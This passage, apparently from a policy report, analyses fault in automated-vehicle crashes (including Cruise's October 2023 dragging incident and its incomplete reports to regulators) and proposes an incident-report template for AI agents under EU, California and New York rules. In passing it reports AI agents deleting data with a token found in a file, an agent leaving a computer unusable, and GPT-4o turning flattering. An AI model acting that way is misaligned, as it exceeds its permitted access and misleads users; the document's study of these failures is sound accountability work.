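In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three crashes in which its cars braked hard and other vehicles hit them from behind. Cruise recalled almost 1,200 cars in August 2024 to change their software. Counting only who hit whom would have favoured the automated cars in all three crashes.

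Wiacek's figures give some idea of how common this could be. When another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, the automated car had already stopped in 78 percent of the crashes with no safety driver and 68 percent of those with one. It was slowing down in 9 and 17 percent, respectively, and moving at a lower steady speed in the rest. The automated car was therefore slowing in about 50 of the 411 crashes, or one in eight. Some of those slowdowns must have been for red lights, so needless braking at the moment of impact probably explains only a small part of the total.

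A stopped car can still be at fault. It may have stopped for no reason a second before the crash, or stopped somewhere it shouldn't have. When another vehicle sideswiped an automated car with no safety driver, the automated car was picking up a passenger in 24 percent of cases. Its fault depends heavily on whether it was at the kerb or blocking a lane. NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary.

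So the inference is strong for a car that was waiting at a red light and much weaker for one that was braking on an open road. To judge a particular crash, an assessor would need to know why the car slowed, how sharply it braked, and how closely the other driver was following. It would also help to know whether automated cars are hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars on the same streets. If they are, something about their driving probably contributes, even if the drivers behind are also careless.

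The 2025 amendment makes crash reports harder to compare over time. If another vehicle hits an automated car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually no longer has to report the crash, but it still does if the automated car hits the other vehicle. The share of reports in which the automated car was hit will therefore tend to fall, even if the cars drive exactly as before.

### Insurance claims as a proxy for fault

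A driver's liability insurance generally pays other people only when that driver was responsible, so insurers routinely decide fault. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, relied on those decisions in a 2024 study that compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* called their work a "non-paid partnership," but the study wasn't independent, because Waymo supplied the data on its cars and its staff helped write the paper.

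The first study, Waymo (2023), covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and reported no injury claims. Human drivers in those areas had 1.11 injury claims per million miles, so they would have had about four over the same distance. If Waymo's true rate had been the same, the chance of no claims would have been roughly 1 in 70, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

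The second study compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with a human baseline drawn from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Newer cars have automatic braking and other safety features, so the study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected from the full human baseline. One or two more injury claims would noticeably change the injury percentage, but Waymo would still have had far fewer than expected.

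Claims against Waymo are better evidence of its fault than a count of crashes, because a driver who hits a stationary Waymo usually has no claim against it. But claims are still an imperfect measure. Waymo might pay a weak claim to avoid a lawsuit, which would make it look more at fault than it was. Claims can also understate Waymo's fault when that fault is shared. Suppose a driver runs a stop sign and the Waymo reacts late, so that the driver is 80 percent at fault. Texas bars claims by anyone more than 50 percent at fault, so Waymo's 20 percent would never appear in the data. California and Arizona would let the driver claim 20 percent of the losses, but many people wouldn't bother.

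Newer research has not yet settled the matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) still relied on the 2024 results, although Waymo had by then reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the insurers' trade association NAMIC says its members still need credible data on the frequency, size and causes of losses and on repair costs before they price automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers may also want a reason to be cautious, but the request for data on causes is sensible, since a claim total can't show whether the software, another driver or a badly placed pickup point was responsible.

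### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

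Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. They found that the Cruise car began to brake about a quarter of a second before it hit her at almost 19 mph. It ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

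The Nissan's driver probably bears most of the fault for the first two impacts, and the woman may bear some for crossing against the signal. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the Cruise car should also have been better at recognising and responding to a collision in the next lane. Fault for the dragging is a separate question. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

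An assessor should therefore separate the injuries as far as the medical evidence allows, because a single set of percentages would hide differences in responsibility between them. The Nissan's driver might still share responsibility for the dragging, since it is foreseeable that someone knocked into the path of a second car will be run over. But Cruise's software made the car move again, and neither the driver nor the woman could have prevented that.

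### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. That day, staff met officials from several agencies and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel found that they had meant to show the dragging through the video rather than describe it, but that poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing the video properly. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise had also shown journalists a version that left out the dragging.

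The written reports were worse, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA described the Nissan's impact, the hard braking and the contact with the pedestrian, but neither it nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging. The details in the first report were broadly accurate, yet anyone reading it would have concluded that the Cruise car had done little wrong.

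The form had fields for how the car was moving before the crash but none for what it did afterwards, so Cruise could report the dragging only in the narrative. That made the dragging easier to leave out, but NHTSA asks for "post-crash details" in the narrative, so Cruise had no good excuse for omitting it.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
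| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and extra reporting for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three payments total about $2.1 million, all for how Cruise reported the crash rather than how its car drove. Fortune reported that Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Because of the settlement, as in the Tempe crash, no court publicly divided the fault.

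The omission probably harmed Cruise much more than the fines did. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, but it also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, an accusation that a prompt and complete account would have avoided.

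### What carries over to software agents

The duty to report an allegation before anyone has verified it would suit software agents well, because logs disappear and the company may need weeks to work out what went wrong. A rule that counts a system as involved if it was active shortly before the harm would also suit them, but a thirty-second window would be far too short, since a bad setting or a half-finished task can cause damage days after a person takes over.

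The Cruise crash also shows why an account of an agent incident should cover what the agent did after the first harm. An agent that deletes a file and then overwrites the backup while trying to fix the mistake has caused harm twice, possibly for different reasons. Investigators should also have the underlying log, because a company's summary can omit the most important part even if every sentence in it is accurate.

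The statistics apply much less well to software agents. A mile of driving is a rough measure of exposure to danger, but there is no shared equivalent for agents. One task might be to summarise a web page and another to spend $40,000, so the number of incidents per thousand tasks would depend mainly on what customers ask for. Counting incidents by type of action, such as incidents per million deletions, would be better. That would require companies to publish how often their agents take each type of action safely, and car companies still don't have to publish even their mileage.

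Agents also have no equivalent of traffic law. When one car hits another from behind, drivers, insurers and judges start from the same rule about keeping a safe distance. There is no such rule for when an agent should ask before ordering 1,000 cartridges. A deployer's written permissions can partly fill this gap, because anyone can check whether an agent did something the deployer had forbidden. But each company writes its own permissions, and a company that forbids very little would record few violations.

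## What an incident report on an AI agent should record

The main laws on AI incidents concentrate on deaths, catastrophic risks and certain sensitive uses, so neither the café company nor PocketOS would have had to report its incident. Either company would still want a report, if only to support a claim or prevent a repeat. The official forms are only a partial model, because they collect much more about the AI system than about the people who instructed it, supervised it or approved its actions.

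### What the existing schemes collect

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are much the same models as those in the EU's systemic-risk category. Two voluntary schemes are broader. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published 29 criteria for describing an incident, and the AI Incident Database collects reports from the news and the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares most of these schemes, and the table draws partly on it.

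| Scheme | Trigger | Who reports, and when | Questions about cause | Coverage of what people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Developer, within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | What went wrong with the system, and the likely cause | No field of its own |
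| EU, general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Developer, within 2 to 15 days | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis | The inputs to the model |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model dangerously deceiving its developer | Developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short description | No field of its own |
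| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer, within 72 hours | A short description | No field of its own |
| OECD criteria | Harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment | Voluntary, no deadline | Direct cause or contributing factor; failures of data, model or system | Categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Anyone, no deadline | Depends on the public sources | Only if the sources mention it |

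Governor Kathy Hochul announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

The European rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring a full account of what caused the harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer has to describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Such a report might show that someone typed a dangerous instruction, but it wouldn't necessarily show that someone else was supposed to be watching.

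The rules for high-risk systems are in Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It has had little to apply to so far, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The amendments didn't change Article 73's date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations they don't address keep their original dates. But until the definition applies, a developer can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Even after that, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

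### How "user error" can keep an incident out of the system

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the "but for" test to decide which incidents a developer must report, and indirect causes count. If an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed as a result, the developer has to report the incident.

The draft then excludes incidents caused by wrong, unexpected use and "unexpected errors by the system-users". The doctor also made an error, so whether that incident is excluded depends on which errors a developer should expect. If the café agent were a high-risk system that had caused a serious enough harm, the software firm would probably want to say that it didn't expect the manager to approve without reading. That would be hard to defend, because approving without reading was common in Wu and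 colleagues' survey.

The larger problem is that the developer makes this judgement first and has an obvious interest in the answer. If it decides that the user was to blame, the authority may never hear of the incident. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft form that accompanies the guidance, lets a developer explain why an incident turned out not to be reportable, but this helps only if the developer has already filed an initial report.

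A safer rule would require the developer to report any serious harm that the system's behaviour contributed to, and leave arguments about the user's share of the fault until afterwards. Authorities would receive more reports of ordinary misuse, but the requirement of serious harm already excludes most trivial cases.

The form's only field about the person operating the system records whether that person was a "professional user". The main narrative field covers what went wrong with the system, the effects and the likely cause. A conscientious developer could describe the manager's four-second approval there, but another could fill in every field without mentioning it, as Cruise did with the dragging of the pedestrian.

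### Records for the report and records for investigators

Ezell and colleagues distinguish the information a report should contain from the records the developer and deployer should keep in case an investigator needs them. The distinction matters because the most useful records are often the most sensitive.

| Kind of record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers |
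| System documents | Exact model and product versions, links to public documentation, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training methods, test results, safeguards, and a log of what changed in each version |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and what access it requires | Every action the agent attempted, what came back, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

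In the café case, a record of the tool's state could settle a dispute, because the supplier's shopping cart just before the order would show whether the page displayed "100 packs" or only "100". In the PocketOS case, the record of how the agent got access would describe the token it found in a file.

The log of changes matters because even a developer may not know why its system started behaving differently. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI later said several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. An outside investigator without a log of those changes would have had little idea what to test.

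These records are still mostly about the agent. Ezell and colleagues mention a case from 2024 in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer. He walked away and forgot it was running, and it made changes that left the computer unusable. A perfect log of the agent's commands would not show that nobody was watching. Nor would it show a supervisor's workload or a boss's complaints about delays, so someone has to ask about these things and record the answers.

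### How long to keep the logs, and who may see them

Full logs don't last long by default. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

Thirty days would be too short for the café company if the cartridges took three weeks to arrive and the argument with the supplier took another two. Lawsuits take even longer. The Benavides estate sued Tesla about two years after the crash. According to act legal, developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

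Keeping all logs for five years would also be risky, because they contain customers' private messages, which could be stolen. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the company keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set longer periods for risky settings such as agents that make purchases. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on somebody noticing the harm before the logs are deleted. The café company would benefit from exporting its own copy of every log for an order above $5,000 and keeping it until the deadline for a legal claim has passed.

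The European Union's amendments now let the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order the companies it supervises to retain data, but such an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

To protect privacy, the writer should replace names with consistent labels, such as "the manager", so that readers can still follow one person through the timeline. This label offers little protection in a company with only one manager, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data. Sometimes the only effective protection is to limit who receives the report.

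Developers can fairly claim secrecy for some records, such as the code around a model. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine the system on the developer's premises, or through a restricted connection, so the code doesn't have to leave. California exempts SB 53 incident reports from its public records law, which protects trade secrets but also keeps injured people from reading the reports. A public version of a report should at least list each kind of record the company withheld and who holds it, so that an injured person's lawyer knows what to ask a court for.

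### The template from Sidhu and colleagues

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that improves on the Commission's. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, so a guess doesn't look like a fact. The reporter also describes what the system did in one field, then explains why in another. For example, "the agent ordered 100 packs" goes in the description, and "the agent misunderstood the clerk" goes under causes.

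That part covers technical factors, how people used the system, how the organisation worked and how it was governed. The reporter ticks boxes such as "user behaviour", "organisational context" and "deployment context", and adds an explanation. In other fields, the reporter compares the system's intended use with its actual use and describes its autonomy and known limitations.

The boxes are still too coarse for assigning fault. "User behaviour" could cover both the clerk's ambiguous sentence and the manager's approval without reading, though the clerk and the manager had different duties. The form for initial and follow-up reports has no separate fields for who granted a permission, what a warning looked like or how long someone had to respond.

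The form also defines the end of an incident as the date when the system returned to normal. That improves on the Commission's form, which leaves the term undefined, but victims can take much longer to recover, so a report should also record the date when they did.

### A template for incidents involving people and agents

The template below combines Ezell and colleagues' records with Sidhu and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty, and adds fields about the people involved. It uses the purchasing agent as the example. Times are in UTC, taken from the agent's clock. The first part covers the agent and how people set it up.

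| Field | Question about fault it helps to answer | Entry in the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Report status and author | Does the writer have an interest in the outcome? | Initial report by the café company, which is both deployer and injured party |
| Systems and versions | Whose product acted, and had it changed recently? | Purchasing agent. Product and model versions unknown; requested from the software firm |
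| Instructions | What did people ask for, and what limits did they set? | Clerk at 14:18:02: "Get 100 filter cartridges from the usual supplier." The firm's standing instructions: requested |
| Permissions, and who granted them | Did the deployer give the agent more power than the job needed? | The agent could order from the supplier, with approval above $5,000. Who chose these settings: unknown |
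| Tool calls | What did the agent do, and had anyone told it to? | 14:20:00, requested approval for 100 packs. 14:31:10, ordered 100 packs. The supplier's record matches |
| Safeguards switched off or missing | Who left the gap, and had anyone warned them? | None known to be off. The product had no check for unusually large orders |

The second part covers the people and what followed.

| Field | Question about fault it helps to answer | Entry in the café case |
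|---|---|---|
| Handovers | Who could have prevented the harm at each moment? | 14:20:00, agent to manager. 14:30:35, manager to agent |
| Warnings shown | Did the supervisor have enough information? | The screen showed 100 packs, 1,000 units and $40,000, but not the usual quantity. Saved copy: requested |
| Time available to respond | Could a careful person have acted in time? | No deadline. The request waited 10 minutes 31 seconds, then stayed open for 4 seconds |
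| Workload | Did the job leave room for care? | About 30 requests that week. The manager's other work that day: unknown |
| Approvals | Who accepted the action, and what did they accept? | The manager's account clicked "approve" at 14:30:35. Whether the manager read the quantity: unknown |
| Harm | How large was the loss, and could anyone have reduced it? | $36,000 for 900 unusable cartridges. The supplier refused returns |
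| Response | Did anyone repair the harm, or make it worse? | The company has copied the logs. No compensation so far |
| Competing accounts | What do the parties disagree about? | Company: the agent should have asked whether "100" meant packs. Software firm: the screen was accurate and the manager approved it |
| Evidence | Who holds the proof, and when will it expire? | The company has the agent's and approval system's logs. The supplier has the order. The firm's retention period: unknown |

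Several entries are "unknown", and these are among the most useful because the investigator can use them to decide what to look for. Who chose the $5,000 threshold matters a good deal, because a manager who set it for convenience is in a different position from one who inherited it from head office.

The time field should record how much time the person had and how much they used. In the café case, the gap between the two counts against the manager. In the PocketOS case, nobody had any useful time once the deletion had started. The café entry also doesn't say whether the manager could have cancelled during the 35 seconds between the approval and the order, and the final report should settle this. If the product had no cancel button, that counts against the software firm.

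The entry for safeguards that were switched off or missing needs to say why, since different parties can be at fault. A customer may have turned the safeguard off, the developer may have shipped the product with it off, or nobody may have built it. "No safeguard was active" would be true in all three cases, so it wouldn't help anyone decide between them.

When accounts conflict, the report should give each one in the party's own words, next to the evidence that party relies on. A writer who merges them into a single story has decided the dispute without saying so. The report can also include the agent's explanation of its own behaviour with these accounts, labelled as text that a model produced after the incident.

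The incident report deliberately has no entry for the manager under competing accounts. The software firm may read the report, so it should not include anything the manager told a safety investigator in confidence. The manager can give a separate statement after taking advice.

Fifteen fields is a lot for a busy company to fill in, but the product could record the instructions, tool calls, handovers, approvals and times automatically. People would then only have to add what isn't in the logs.

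### Reports in stages and from several companies

Nobody could complete every field in the first few days. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a full one. According to Act Legal, developers under the code of practice for general-purpose models send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

For the café company, the initial report might contain only what is in the logs. A follow-up would add the software versions and the saved screen, and the final report would include any replays or blind tests. Each version should remain available after the next replaces it. Otherwise readers can't see what changed, as when someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from Amazon's internal document.

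Repairs can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a developer investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, changed settings and edited log files as examples to consider. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission, so the rule shouldn't delay an urgent fix by much.

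When several companies are involved, each usually holds a different part of the evidence. Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's reporting duties. This works when there is one developer and one deployer, but it has no obvious place for a company like Railway, which was neither.

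Reports about one incident can also go to different authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it must usually report to the AI Office, while other developers report to national authorities. A leak of personal data can require a report under privacy law as well, normally within 72 hours.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving reports give each incident a number that later reports can cite, and let the reporter describe each contributing system separately. That number could also link reports from different companies. Each company should complete only the fields for which it has evidence, and leave any contradictions between the reports in place. PocketOS would then report that the backups were gone, Railway would report that copies survived offsite, and a reader could see that this point needed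 checking.

A shared incident number requires a rule for what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues treat as an open problem. The deletions at Railway on 13 and 24 April had different victims, and different people were in control, so treating them as one incident would confuse two questions of fault. But both involved the same command, so the second report should refer to the first.

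### Near misses

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as an incident, but without the harm. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

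Most AI reporting laws would not cover a near miss like the United flight. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's definition is a partial exception because it includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it depends largely on public reports, and newspapers seldom cover an order that a manager refused.

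If the café manager had noticed the 1,000 units and clicked "refuse", the agent would still have made the same mistake. The company should record that refusal because it shows that the agent misreads quantities. Refusals are also evidence about the manager. If the company records only losses, it can't tell a manager who caught nine bad orders and missed the tenth from one who has never refused an order.

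For a refusal, five of the fields would usually be enough: the version, the instruction, the attempted action, what stopped it, and the harm it might have caused. The company could write a full report if the same near miss happened again, or if only luck had prevented a serious loss.

Automatic monitoring won't find all of these events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Many of the people best placed to report a near miss also made the mistake that led to it, so they need a reason to come forward.

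### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 after a TWA crash, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems in confidence. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report.

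A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it for five years after being found in violation. The reporting system has received more than two million reports. They can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people choose whether to file them.

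A similar system for AI agents could protect a manager who reports accidentally approving a bad order, but not one who approved it for a bribe. It should protect individuals rather than companies, because a developer that could escape penalties by reporting its own defective product would have less reason to fix the product before selling it.

The aviation system can't be copied directly. Its main attraction is the FAA's promise not to suspend a licence, but the café manager has no licence and is afraid of the employer instead. The promise therefore has to come from the employer or from employment law. There is also no equivalent of NASA. Ezell and colleagues note that no dedicated, secure system exists for sharing detailed AI incident data. An industry association or a university could perhaps run one, if companies trusted it with their logs.

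Protecting the manager from punishment shouldn't stop the injured person from claiming compensation, just as the FAA's promise doesn't stop a passenger from suing. If the manager's confidential account stays private, the claimant can still use the approval log, the saved screen and the supplier's records. The decision is harder when the account is the only evidence of what happened, because withholding it may defeat a good claim, while disclosing it may discourage the next person from speaking. It seems better to protect the account and require companies to keep better logs, since a claimant shouldn't have to depend on a confession.

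### Whether the report should state fault

There is a reasonable case for stating in the report who was at fault. Readers will draw their own conclusions anyway, and leaving this out can make a preventable loss look unavoidable. An injured person who can't afford an investigation may have only the report to rely on.

But the company that writes the first report usually has something to lose, and it writes before the evidence is complete. Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as "user error" shows how much a short label can leave out. Many liability policies also forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so a written admission can cause trouble with the insurer. A company that has to state fault may therefore blame somebody else or write as little as possible.

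Under the disclaimer in the European Commission's draft reporting form, submitting the form is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the harm. This protects companies, but the disclaimer doesn't mention the people involved. A developer could therefore report that a nurse misused the system while formally admitting nothing about the system. Any disclaimer should also cover people such as the nurse.

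The report should record the facts that bear on fault and leave the finding of fault to a separate document. That document should give its reasons, and its author should first let everyone it criticises respond. The categories on the report form should also avoid implying fault. "Human error" suggests that a person was to blame, while "approved after four seconds" is a fact that the manager and the software firm can both accept. This approach is stricter than aviation's under Annex 13, where accident reports often contain findings that imply blame.

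Leaving fault out of the report is probably not a serious loss, because the evidence suggests that naming a responsible party doesn't reliably lead to accountability. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

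The study relies on public reports, so it misses private settlements and unpublicized repairs, and incidents that attract journalists are probably unusual in other ways. It still gives a good reason to include the "response" field and keep it updated. If the software firm promises to make its agent ask about unusual quantities, the final report should record whether the firm made that change and whether anyone repaid the café company.
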